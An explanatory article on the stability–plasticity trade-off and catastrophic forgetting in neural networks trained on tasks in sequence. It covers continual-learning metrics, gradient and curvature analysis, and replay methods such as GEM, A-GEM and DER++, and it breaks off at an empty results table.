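# The stability–plasticity trade-off in neural networks trained on one task after another, and losses that count both old and new tasks

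## What is the stability–plasticity trade-off, and how is it measured?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. It passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through successive layers that multiply it by weights, add up the results and apply a simple nonlinear function. The output might be a probability for each possible label. Training searches for weights that give good outputs by lowering a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are far from the right answers and low when they are close. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights, L is the loss and η is a small step size called the learning rate.

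A task is a dataset together with the loss that training should minimise on it. For example, telling cats from dogs in ten thousand labelled photographs is a task. Ordinary training assumes that the algorithm can sample at random from all the data throughout training. But tasks often arrive one at a time, and the data for the first may be unavailable when the second arrives. Learning in this situation is called continual learning, which *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time.

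A network trained on one task after another needs both stability and plasticity, which tend to conflict. Stability is keeping performance on tasks learned earlier, and plasticity is the ability to learn the current task, or a future one, well and quickly. If the weights barely change, the network keeps its old skills but doesn't learn the new task. If they change freely, it learns the new task but usually gets worse at the old ones, because the same weights are used for both and the new task's gradient carries no information about the old tasks. Researchers call a sharp loss of performance on old tasks catastrophic forgetting.

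### Grossberg's dilemma

The terms are older than the current field and come from theories of the brain. Stephen Grossberg, a mathematician and cognitive scientist, traces the name "stability–plasticity dilemma" to his 1980 paper. His encyclopaedia article *Adaptive resonance theory* (Grossberg, 2013) illustrates the dilemma with the example that people learn to recognise a new friend without suddenly forgetting their family's faces. *Some psychophysiological and pharmacological correlates of a developmental, cognitive, and motivational theory* (Grossberg, 1984) states the problem more fully, as how to get "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". An adult's sense of where to reach for a seen object is stable, yet it adapts rapidly when the person looks through inverting prisms. Grossberg asked what stops memory that can change so fast for an important event from changing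 just as fast in response to every passing fluctuation.

Machine-learning researchers now ask a somewhat narrower question, which assumes that the old tasks are worth keeping. Grossberg did not think they always are, and in the 2013 article he points out that the brain should not preserve the motor settings that suited an infant's body, so catastrophic forgetting is a good property for that kind of learning.

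The opposite failure, too much stability, has its own literature in psychology. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, connect catastrophic forgetting with the "entrenchment effect", in which a network makes fewer errors on items it met early in training than on items it met late, even when both occur equally often overall. People show something similar with words they learned in childhood. Mermillod and his co-authors treat the two effects as ends of one continuum and complain that researchers had mostly studied them in separate fields. (A gradual loss of the ability to learn anything new, over many tasks, is a related trouble in modern networks.)

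### The first demonstrations

Early neural-network researchers expected new learning to disturb old learning only mildly. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and his co-authors speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that this was wrong, at least for the networks they tried. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts the best-known experiment. They first trained a standard network on the 17 "ones" addition facts, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" facts, from 2+1 to 2+9 and from 1+2 to 9+2, and kept testing it on the ones. Within one to five learning trials on the new facts, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%.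 Five trials later they were down to 1%, and by trial 15 the network got none of the old facts right.

The result was alarming because people forget more gradually. In a classic study, Barnes and Underwood asked subjects to learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, then new adjectives for the same syllables, and the subjects' memory of the first pairs faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a version of the same exercise, its memory of the first pairs collapsed, so they called the forgetting "catastrophic". Roger Ratcliff reported the same kind of loss in 1990, across several types of network and several input sizes, and the two papers usually share the credit for identifying the problem.

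A network that forgets when it learns tasks in sequence can often learn them all if their examples are mixed during training, so forgetting does not necessarily mean that the network lacks capacity. The amount of forgetting also depends on how it is measured. The early studies counted a pattern as forgotten when the network's outputs were too far from the correct ones. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old material, and they often found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn it very quickly. French adds that later work found cases where the network could not relearn the old material so quickly.

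### Three settings

What counts as remembering also depends on what the network has to do at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias distinguished three settings in 2018, and nearly all of the literature now uses them. For example, a network might learn to separate images of handwritten 0s from 1s, and then 2s from 3s.

In **task-incremental learning**, the network receives each test image together with a label for its task, first or second. If the second task is to tell 2s from 3s, a network shown a 2 only has to choose between those two digits. Each task can therefore have its own output layer, or even its own network. Using a separate network per task prevents forgetting entirely but is wasteful, so the challenge is to do better by letting the tasks share what they have in common.

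In **domain-incremental learning**, the tasks share the same output labels, and the network is not told which task an image comes from. For example, each task might be to classify digits as even or odd. After training on the second task, the network must still classify the 0s from the first task as even and the 1s as odd. A more practical example is a driving system that has to do the same job in different weather.

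In **class-incremental learning**, each task adds new labels, and the network must identify which of the four digits it is shown. It therefore has to tell 0 from 2, although no training task included both. Van de Ven and colleagues note that working out which task an example belongs to is often especially difficult in this setting.

The choice of setting can change what a result means. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) argue in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* for testing without task labels. They point out that if each task contained a single class, naming the task would give away the answer. Accuracy measured with task labels is therefore weak evidence of how well a method would do without them.

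### The accuracy matrix

The usual way to record results comes from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017). After training the network on each of T tasks, the experimenter tests it on every task's test set and records the accuracies in a table, R. The entry R[i,j] is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. The diagonal entries R[j,j] show how well the network did on each task just after learning it. Entries below the diagonal show its accuracy on earlier tasks after it has trained on later ones, and entries above the diagonal show its accuracy on tasks it hasn't trained on yet.

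Here is such a matrix for three tasks, with invented numbers. Each task has two labels, and the network is told which task each input comes from, so guessing would score 0.50.

| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

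Average accuracy is the mean of the last row: (0.74 + 0.86 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.85.

Backward transfer measures how later learning affects accuracy on earlier tasks. It is the average, over every task except the last, of the final accuracy minus the accuracy just after learning that task, R[T,j] − R[j,j]. Task 1 gives 0.74 − 0.90 = −0.16 and task 2 gives 0.86 − 0.96 = −0.10, so backward transfer is −0.13. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive one would mean that later learning had improved accuracy on earlier tasks.

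Chaudhry and colleagues instead measure forgetting by subtracting the final accuracy on a task from the best accuracy the network had on it at any earlier point in the sequence. Accuracy on task 1 peaked at 0.94, after training on task 2, so its forgetting is 0.94 − 0.74 = 0.20, and the average over the two old tasks is 0.15. The two measures differ because training on task 2 improved accuracy on task 1, and training on task 3 then reduced it. Backward transfer compares only the accuracy just after learning a task with the final accuracy, so it leaves out the rise in between.

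Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a later task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compute it from the entries just above the diagonal: the accuracy on task j before any training on it, R[j−1,j], minus the accuracy of an untrained network with random weights. If the untrained network's accuracy is 0.50, forward transfer is 0.05 for task 2 and 0.13 for task 3, an average of 0.09. This measures only the benefit present before training on the new task begins, not whether earlier learning lets the network learn that task faster. It is close to meaningless in class-incremental learning, because a network that has never been trained on a 3 has not learned to output "3".

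Any one of these metrics can mislead on its own. Van de Ven and colleagues compare a very plastic network, which scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, with a rigid one that scores the reverse. Both average 50%. Backward transfer separates them, but it favours the rigid network, which lost no accuracy on the first task because it never learned the second. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend preferring the model with more backward and forward transfer when average accuracies are similar. In this example, that advice favours stability. Measuring plasticity also requires the diagonal, which gives the accuracy on each task just after training on it.

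### The joint loss

How good could the numbers be? The usual reference point is a network trained on everything at once. If L₁, L₂, …, Lₜ are the losses of the t tasks seen so far, each computed on all of that task's data, the joint loss is their average:

J(θ) = (1/t) · (L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + Lₜ(θ))

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato made a sequence of 20 tasks from handwritten digits, with 1,000 images per task. Each task rotated the digits by a different fixed angle and used the same ten labels. A small network trained on the tasks in order, with one pass over each, finished with an average accuracy of 0.53. The same network reached 0.83 when trained on the images from all 20 tasks shuffled together. With five passes, accuracy fell to 0.43 for training in order and rose to 0.89 for shuffled training.

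Backward transfer for the network trained in order was −0.08 after one pass per task and −0.40 after five. Combining these with the average accuracies gives the mean of the diagonal, which is the network's average accuracy on each task just after learning it. This was about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five. The extra training therefore made the network much better at each new task but worse on the sequence as a whole.

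Chaudhry and colleagues use the reference point to measure lost plasticity, which they call intransigence. For the newest task k, it is the accuracy of a network trained on all the data so far minus R[k,k], the accuracy of the network trained in sequence. If a jointly trained network scored 0.97 on task 3 of the invented matrix, intransigence there would be 0.02. Methods that hold the weights in place do badly on this measure, as expected. In the comparisons in the survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023), plain sequential training with no protection for old tasks had the best intransigence.

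Methods that forget less usually show more intransigence, but Chaudhry and colleagues think this suggests either that the network is full or that the method uses its capacity badly. Only the first would make the trade-off unavoidable. Joint training is a reference, not a strict upper limit. On the rotated digits with one pass, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's proposed method scored 0.86, slightly above the shuffled baseline.

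The obvious remedy is to keep all the data and retrain on it, as companies do. Van de Ven and colleagues report that practitioners tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals, despite the expense, partly because continuing to train an existing network on old and new data together often gives unsatisfactory results. Chen and Liu (2018), in a textbook chapter also titled *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, rate joint training good on both old and new tasks, but it is slow, needs a lot of storage and requires every earlier dataset. The time and storage needed grow with each task. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that alternatives such as a separate model for every task only shift the resource demands elsewhere.

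Sometimes the old data is unavailable regardless of cost. A hospital may be allowed to use patients' scans for one project but have to delete them afterwards. A firm that adapts a downloaded model may never have had the original training data, and records can also get lost.

The joint loss itself shows what goes missing in such cases. Write L_new for the loss on the current task and L_old for the average loss over the t − 1 earlier ones. Then

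J(θ) = (1/t) · (L_new(θ) + (t − 1) · L_old(θ))

Computing L_new and its gradient takes only the current data, but computing L_old takes all the old data at every step. Most training objectives proposed for continual learning keep L_new and replace L_old with something easier to compute.

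## Why does learning a new task overwrite an old one?

A network that trains only on new data follows the gradient of L_new, and whatever happens to the old tasks is a side effect. A short calculation gives its size. Write g_new and g_old for the gradients of the new and old losses at the current weights θ. One step on the new task moves the weights to θ − η·g_new, and for a small step the old loss changes by about

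−η · (g_old · g_new) + ½η² · (g_newᵀ H_old g_new)

The first term depends on the dot product g_old · g_new, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the dot product is positive, the step that lowers the new loss also lowers the old one. If it is negative, the step raises the old loss, which researchers call interference.

The second term depends on the curvature of the old loss, given by its Hessian, H_old. This matrix of second derivatives describes how the old gradient changes as the weights change. The term is large if the step is in a direction where the old loss curves sharply upwards, and zero if the old loss has no curvature in that direction.

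If the network has already fitted the old task and its weights are at a minimum of the old loss, then g_old = 0 and the first term vanishes whatever the new gradient is. That leaves only the curvature term, which can't be negative at a minimum. To this approximation, training on the new task cannot lower the old training loss, only raise it or leave it unchanged.

One step raises the old loss only slightly, because the increase is proportional to η², which is tiny. But once the weights have left the minimum, the old gradient is no longer zero, and each further step in the same direction raises the old loss by more. After a total movement δ, the old loss has risen by about ½ · δᵀ H_old δ, so moving twice as far in the same direction raises it four times as much. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) uses this expansion to argue that networks forget less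 when training on the first task ends in a wide, gently curved minimum. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies it to language models fine-tuned on safety and capability tasks in turn, and suggests that differences in curvature could explain why models forget safety tasks more.

The gradient of the old task's loss is rarely exactly zero in practice. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, trained small networks on pairs of two-class image tasks and estimated both terms 20 steps into the second task. With a separate pair of outputs for each task, the slope term made up 25–35% of their combined size when the network had learned the first task well, but 57% for a small network that reached only 78% accuracy. Dropping the slope term is therefore a fair approximation only when the network has learned the old task well.

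### A model with two weights

A model with two weights, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is enough to show the mechanism. Task A has one example, the input (1, 0) with target 1, so its squared error is (w₁ − 1)². Task B has one example, the input (1, 1) with target 0, so its squared error is (w₁ + w₂)².

Suppose the weights start at (0, 0) and the model trains on A. A's second input is zero, so the gradient only changes w₁, and the weights end at (1, 0), where the error on A is zero. The model now outputs 1 on task B, where it should output 0. The gradient of B's squared error at this point is (2, 2), because both of B's inputs are 1, so gradient descent lowers both weights by the same amount until they sum to zero, at (0.5, −0.5). The model now solves B, but it outputs 0.5 on A instead of 1, so its squared error on A has risen to 0.25.

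The expansion predicts this exactly. The slope term vanishes because A's gradient is zero at (1, 0). A's loss has curvature 2 along w₁ and none along w₂, so the curvature term is ½η² · (2 · 2²) = 4η². With η = ¼, a single step takes the weights to (0.5, −0.5), and the curvature term is 0.25.

This forgetting was avoidable, because the weights (1, −1) solve both tasks and gradient descent on the joint loss would find them. Limited capacity can also cause forgetting, but this model had room for both tasks, so the cause here is the training procedure. Changing only w₂ would have solved B without affecting A, but B's loss depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, so its gradient is the same for both weights and gradient descent changes them equally.

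In this example, half of B's update, measured by squared length, went in the one direction that mattered to A. In a large network, the loss typically curves steeply in only a few of its many directions, so a random step would mostly miss them. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly 10% of the new-task update, again by squared length, lay in the 0.06% of directions where the old task's loss curved most steeply. Because of this alignment, the update raised the old loss about a thousand times as much as a random change of the same size would have. The curvature term tracked the early rise in the old loss well, while the slope term captured little of it.

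The alignment also appeared when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similar data does not fully explain it. Peng et al. attribute it to the weights left by the old task. Training tends to make a network's weight matrices low-rank, meaning that they pass on signals mainly along a few directions. The old loss's curvature and the new task's gradient both depend on these matrices, which push both into the same small subspace. The paper's proof covers only deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers. In those networks, the alignment is weakest with one layer, jumps with two, and keeps growing with depth.

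### Each task as a projection

The two-weight example has a geometric interpretation that extends to longer sequences of tasks. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 0 solves task B, and these pairs form a line. Training on B moved the weights from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), the nearest point on that line.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, start from the fact that gradient descent does this in any linear regression where each task has more weights than independent examples. Such a task has infinitely many perfect solutions. Gradient descent only moves the weights along the task's own inputs, so if it runs until the error is zero, it stops at the solution closest to where it started. In other words, it projects the old weights onto the new task's solution space. If X holds the task's inputs, y its targets and X⁺ is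 the pseudo-inverse of X, the update is

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + X⁺(y − X·wₜ₋₁)

For task B this gives (1, 0) − ½ · (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5), as before. Evron et al. also assume that a single set of weights, w*, solves every task, so any forgetting they find comes from the order of training.

Projecting the weights onto a space that contains w* never moves them further from w*. In the example, their distance to (1, −1), which solves both tasks, falls from 1.41 at the start to 1 after task A and 0.71 after task B. Training on B therefore brings the weights closer to solving both tasks, even though it raises the error on A.

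How bad can it get? Evron and colleagues measure forgetting as the average squared error over all the tasks seen so far, scaled so that it can't exceed 1. They construct sequences of k tasks, each seen once, in which forgetting comes within about 1/√k of that maximum. In a long enough sequence, the model therefore loses almost everything, although it learned each task perfectly when the task arrived. The construction tilts each solution space only slightly from the one before, so each projection barely shortens the distance to w*. The tilts add up until the last solution space is almost at right angles to most of the earlier ones. This is a worst case, and an ordinary sequence may do much better. (For two tasks seen once, nothing is forgotten if their inputs span the same directions or perpendicular ones.)

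Forgetting shrinks if the two-weight model repeats the tasks. Training on A again moves it from (0.5, −0.5) to (1, −0.5), and training on B again takes it to (0.75, −0.75). The error on A is now 0.0625, a quarter of what it was, and each further cycle divides it by four. Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting always shrinks toward zero when a fixed set of tasks repeats in a cycle. With T tasks (three or more), d weights and k training rounds, each on a single task, forgetting is at most T²/√k or T²·d/k, whichever is smaller. They also show that worst-case forgetting can't shrink faster than in proportion to T²/k. These guarantees are weak in practice. With ten tasks, the first bound gives no useful limit until the model has been through the cycle a thousand times.

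Later work has tightened the theory. In *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, Yu and Diakonikolas (2026) study cycles in which each task is a single example. They replace the factor that grows with the square of the number of tasks with one that measures how strongly the inputs correlate, which is much smaller when the correlations are weak. When tasks come in random order, Evron and colleagues' bound is proportional to d/k and doesn't depend on the number of tasks. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) gives the first rate that doesn't depend on the number of weights either. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, Schliserman and Koren (2026) trace the improvements since then, from 1/k^¼ to the best possible rate of 1/k. Dereziński and Dong reached that rate first, and Schliserman and Koren prove it more simply.

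So a linear model can recover from forgetting without protective measures, provided the old tasks keep coming back. Nonlinear networks don't have this guarantee. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a broad class of deep classifiers also projects the weights onto each task's solution set, if training includes a vanishingly small penalty for moving away from the previous weights. But these sets can be curved or split into separate pieces, and repeatedly projecting between them may never reach a point they share.

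The counterexample from Schliserman and colleagues has two tasks and four weights. One input feature is strong but points to opposite answers in the two tasks, while a weaker feature points to the right answer in both. A joint solution has to put a large weight on the weak feature. Starting from zero, though, the smallest change to the weights that solves either task alone uses the strong feature, so training keeps flipping the sign of that feature's effect and never uses the weak one. The network keeps forgetting, whatever the order of the tasks and however many times they are repeated. But Schliserman and colleagues also prove that in smooth networks, training that starts close enough to a joint solution converges to one quickly. They suggest that this may describe the fine-tuning of large pretrained models, which often do fairly well on new tasks before any further training.

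### Which changes reach the old outputs?

A network's internal responses to old inputs can change a lot without affecting its answers. *Keep Moving* (Anthes, Thorat and colleagues, 2023) separates harmful changes from harmless ones. It studies task-incremental networks that share every layer across tasks except the output layer, or readout. Each task has its own readout, which stays fixed after training on that task ends.

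Let h be the activations that the last shared layer passes to the readout for an image from an old task. Training on a new task changes them by Δh. The readout computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations, so the scores change only if Δh has a component along at least one class's weight vector. These vectors span the readout's range, and the directions perpendicular to all of them form its null space. The null space is usually much larger. A readout for ten classes on a layer of 128 units has a range of at most ten dimensions, which leaves at least 118 in which the activations can change without affecting the old scores.

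Anthes and colleagues first used the split to diagnose existing methods. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then on ten tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100. They measured stability as the final accuracy on the first task and plasticity as the accuracy on the last task. They varied the strength of each method and compared methods at similar levels of stability.

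Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence, which penalise changes to weights that seem important for old tasks, became stable but clearly lost plasticity. They restricted activation changes in both the null space and the range, although restricting changes in the null space does nothing for stability. Replay and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, which both store old examples, kept their plasticity even at very high stability. Their activations kept changing in both subspaces, so even changes in the range aren't always harmful. Anthes et al. suggest that the stored examples let these methods find changes that preserve or even improve the old answers.

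That comparison only shows a correlation, so they also controlled the changes directly. They trained a linear network with a single hidden layer of 11 units on the digits 0–4 and then on 5–9. During the second task, they split each update to the hidden layer into its range and null-space parts for the first readout, then scaled the range part by α and the null-space part by β. With α = 0 and β = 1, the network learned only in the null space. It was about as stable as a network with its hidden layer frozen, and as plastic as one with no restrictions. Reducing β as well made it worse at the new task and no better at the old one. In this small network, the trade-off between stability and plasticity almost disappeared.

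Harmless directions are harder to find in deep nonlinear networks, because they differ from layer to layer and shift as the weights change. Anthes and colleagues estimated them from the old task's gradients, which they recomputed every 200 steps using old data. In a convolutional network trained on two halves of CIFAR-10, restricting learning to the estimated directions prevented almost all forgetting and slightly reduced plasticity. Because the method needs old data, it is more useful for analysis than for training.

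The split also relies on the old readout staying fixed. When tasks share outputs, training on the new task changes that readout, so keeping activation changes in the null space would no longer be enough to preserve the old outputs. In Kwapong's experiments, after training on a second pair of handwritten digits, accuracy on the first pair fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points when each task had its own two outputs, and by 35 points when both tasks used the same two.

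## How do stored examples keep old tasks in the loss?

Replay keeps a small sample of the old data and uses it to estimate L_old. During each task, the training algorithm saves some examples in a replay buffer. During later tasks it trains on new and stored examples together, with the objective

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · L_old(θ)

where L_old is now the average loss on the stored examples. The old-task weight λ sets how much the old tasks count. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, use a simple training loop:

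1. Take a small batch of examples from the current task (ten in their experiments).
2. Draw a batch of the same size at random from the buffer.
3. Take one gradient step on the two batches together.
4. Update the buffer with the new examples, and repeat.

With equal batches, λ = 1 no matter how many old tasks there are. The joint loss corresponds to λ = t − 1, so from the third task on, this loop gives the old tasks less weight than the joint loss.

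The buffer has a fixed size, so the algorithm needs a rule for which examples to keep, even when the total amount of data is unknown. Reservoir sampling is such a rule. A buffer with M slots saves the first M examples. When the n-th example arrives after that, the algorithm picks a random whole number from 1 to n. If the number is M or less, the new example overwrites the one in that slot, and otherwise the algorithm discards it. The new example therefore enters with probability M/n. An earlier example was in the buffer with probability M/(n − 1) and stays with probability (n − 1)/n, so the probability that it is still there is also M/n. So the buffer is always a uniform random sample of the examples seen so far, and the method works without marked boundaries between tasks.

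A uniform sample can miss whole classes when the buffer is tiny. With 85 slots and 85 equally common classes, each class has about a 37% chance of having no stored example. A ring buffer avoids this by reserving slots for each class and filling them with that class's latest examples.

Replay solves the two-weight example. The model starts at (1, 0), having learned task A, and the buffer holds A's only example. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of ¼, the first step goes to (0.5, −0.5), as it did without replay, and damages task A. There, A's gradient is (−1, 0) and B's is zero, so the next step goes to (0.75, −0.5) and begins to repair the damage. After ten steps the weights are about (0.95, −0.91) and both errors are below 0.003. Training converges to (1, −1), the only weights that solve both tasks. The minimum is the same for any positive λ because both losses can reach zero together.

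### Using old examples as a constraint

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rejected this objective in 2017 because they thought it would obviously overfit. A network trained repeatedly on a handful of stored images could memorise them and still fail on other images from the same task. Their method, gradient episodic memory (GEM), instead uses the buffer to check each step.

At every step, GEM computes the new task's gradient g and, for each old task k, the gradient g_k of the loss on that task's stored examples. If g · g_k is zero or positive for every old task, a small step along −g should not raise any old loss, and GEM takes it. If any of these dot products is negative, GEM replaces g with the closest vector that has no conflicts:

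minimise ½‖g − g̃‖² subject to g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every old task k

GEM allows losses on old tasks to fall but aims to keep them from rising, so learning a new task can improve performance on earlier ones (positive backward transfer). Its optimization problem has one unknown per weight, but an equivalent form has only one per old task. Most of the extra computation and memory goes to computing and storing a gradient for every old task. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that, in a test on radar signals with ten tasks, GEM used 183 MB of memory, compared with about 35 MB for replay, and its training time per task grew to ten times that of plain fine-tuning.

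Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, cut this cost by using a single gradient, g_ref, computed on a random batch from the whole buffer. Averaged GEM, or A-GEM, leaves g alone if g · g_ref is not negative. Otherwise it uses

g̃ = g − (g · g_ref / g_ref · g_ref) · g_ref

which removes the part of g that conflicts with g_ref. On their benchmarks A-GEM was about as accurate as GEM, about 100 times faster, and needed about a tenth of the memory.

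The two-weight model shows what the projection does. Starting from (1, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, one step on task B leads to (0.8, −0.2). There the gradient of B's loss is g = (1.2, 1.2) and the gradient of A's is g_ref = (−0.4, 0). Their dot product is −0.48, so they conflict. Since g_ref · g_ref = 0.16, the projected gradient is

(1.2, 1.2) + 3 · (−0.4, 0) = (0, 1.2)

The step now changes only w₂, which lowers the error on B without affecting A. Every later step does the same, and the weights end at (0.8, −0.8). The model solves B, but its error on A stays at 0.04. This error comes from the first step, when A's gradient was zero and the constraint had no effect. Replay would have continued to (1, −1), because its old-task term keeps lowering the old loss, while the constraint only stops it from rising further. A smaller learning rate would reduce the error. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also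 add a small constant that biases GEM's projections towards lowering the old losses.

With one old task, GEM and A-GEM make the same correction. With several, A-GEM protects only the average old loss. Suppose g = (1, 1) and two old tasks have gradients (−1, 0) and (2, 0). The average of these gradients, (0.5, 0), doesn't conflict with g, so A-GEM takes the step even though it raises the first task's loss. GEM would use (0, 1) instead. Because GEM is stricter, it can block a step that would lower the average old loss. As the number of tasks grew, almost every step violated at least one of GEM's constraints.

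### Does training on the buffer overfit?

The 2019 study by Chaudhry and colleagues tested the overfitting objection on four sequences of image tasks. The network saw each new example only once and was told which task each test image came from. One sequence had 17 tasks of five classes each, taken from CIFAR-100. With one stored image per class, replay with a ring buffer finished with an average accuracy of 56.2%, compared with 54.9% for A-GEM and 40.6% for a network with no protection. With 13 images per class, replay with reservoir sampling reached 68.5%, about the same as the 68.3% of a network trained on all the tasks together, while A-GEM reached 63.1%. Training took 116 seconds with replay, 230 with A-GEM and 87 with no protection.

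Reservoir sampling did worst of the replay variants with one stored image per class (53.1%), because it often dropped early classes altogether. It did best with 13 images per class. The study therefore proposes starting with reservoir sampling and switching to guaranteed slots once any old class is down to its last stored image.

The network did memorise the buffer, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had predicted, but this did less harm than they expected. In a follow-up experiment, a network learned to read digits and then learned the same digits rotated by a set angle, with ten stored images from the first task. Its accuracy on the first task started at 85% and fell to 40% after training on the ten stored images alone. At every angle, training on the stored images and the new task together gave better accuracy on the first task than training on the new task alone. Chaudhry and colleagues conclude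 that the new task's data acts as a regulariser, keeping the network from fitting the stored images in ways that don't carry over to other images. This depends on the tasks being related. When the rotation was so large that the tasks nearly contradicted each other (an upside-down 2 can look like a 5), training on both gave 30% accuracy on the first task, worse than training on the stored images alone.

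### Storing the network's old outputs

A label records only the right answer. The network's outputs hold more information, such as that a particular 2 looks rather like a 3. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, store the outputs as well. When an image x enters the buffer, their method DER++ saves its label y and the network's current logits z, which are the scores for each class before the network turns them into probabilities. The loss is

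L(θ) = L_new(θ) + α · E[‖z − h_θ(x)‖²] + β · E[ℓ(y, f_θ(x))]

Here h_θ(x) is the network's current logits for the stored image, f_θ(x) its current probabilities and ℓ the usual classification loss. E is the average over the buffer, estimated during training from a separate random batch for each term. The β term is ordinary replay, and the α term is a form of distillation, since it trains the network to reproduce the outputs of earlier versions of itself.

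The label term matters because reservoir sampling saves images throughout training. An image saved soon after a new task begins is stored with logits that still favour the old classes, and the label term corrects for this. Buzzega and colleagues report that α = β = 0.5 works reliably.

The comparison uses CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes. The table gives average percent accuracy after the last task. The first three columns are for class-incremental learning and the last is for task-incremental learning.

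| Method | 200 stored images | 500 stored images | 5,120 stored images | 200 stored images, task given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 61.0 |
| A-GEM | 20.0 | 22.7 | 22.0 | 83.9 |
| GEM | 25.5 | 26.2 | 25.3 | 90.4 |
| Replay | 44.8 | 57.7 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| DER++ | 64.9 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 91.9 |
| Joint training | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 98.3 |

A network that could recognize only the last two classes would score 20% in the first three columns. A-GEM scored barely higher, even with 25 times as many stored images. GEM and A-GEM helped far more when the network was told the task, so good results in that setting are weak evidence of good results in the harder one. DER++ had its largest lead over plain replay with the smallest buffer, and the lead shrank to under three points with 5,120 images. This fits the idea that the outputs add information that more images would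 also supply.

Replay can also leave the network biased towards new classes, because current data far outnumbers the stored examples. A class's logit depends on how well the direction of the network's internal activations matches that of the class's weight vector, and on the lengths of both. To reduce the bias, Lin, Feng and Lee (2026), in *DLER*, score new images by direction alone and stored images by a mixture of the direction score and the full logit. They found that using direction helps the network learn new classes quickly but makes it prone to this bias, while the lengths help to preserve old knowledge.

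### What must the buffer cover?

Most of these tests used small images and closely matched tasks. *The Effectiveness of Memory Replay in Large Scale Continual Learning* (Balaji, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2020) tested the methods on 11 varied tasks on photographs of building interiors, such as estimating depth, finding edges and classifying scenes. It measured forgetting as the percentage increase in a task's test loss since the network learned that task. Forgetting was 192% with no protection, 170% with the weight penalty EWC, 39% with A-GEM and 15% with replay of 256 examples per task. The stored examples took up 0.44 GB, compared with 410 GB for the full data.

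With only 64 examples per task, replay forgot about as much as A-GEM did with 256 (40% against 39%). But replay's final losses were on average 21% worse than those of a jointly trained network, while A-GEM's were 49% worse. Since the two methods forgot about equally, A-GEM's worse final losses suggest that it learned the new tasks less well.

Replay also works on physical robots. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, trained a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements on five single-arm tasks in turn. Its average score at the end was 31.4 out of 100 without replay and 97.2 with it. Joint training with the same amount of computation scored 82.6, mostly because it scored only 33.3 on one task. It averaged 94.9 on the other four. Replay also beat joint training on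 each of five two-armed tasks.

A buffer holding 2% of the demonstrations was enough to make backward transfer positive. Backward transfer was −9.0 with 0.2% of the demonstrations, +0.3 with 2% and +1.5 with 20%. Storing more examples does not always help. In another robot-learning study, *ACCRUE* (2026), 10 to 20 stored episodes per finished task were too few to preserve old behaviour, but going from 100 to 200 made the results worse.

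When developers fine-tune a large pretrained model, the old tasks are everything the model could already do. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing some of a language model's original training data into the fine-tuning set, which was possible because that data is public.

In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this with a pretrained robot model on a simulated benchmark of ten tasks. They collected new demonstrations for the five tasks the model did badly on, starting each one from the point where the model became unsure what to do. They then fine-tuned the model on the new data mixed with different amounts of old data. Full replay used all the model's earlier training data from the benchmark family, one-suite replay used only the data for the ten test tasks, and targeted replay used only the data for the five weak tasks. The table shows the percentage of successful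 attempts.

| Fine-tuning data | All ten tasks | Five weak tasks | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
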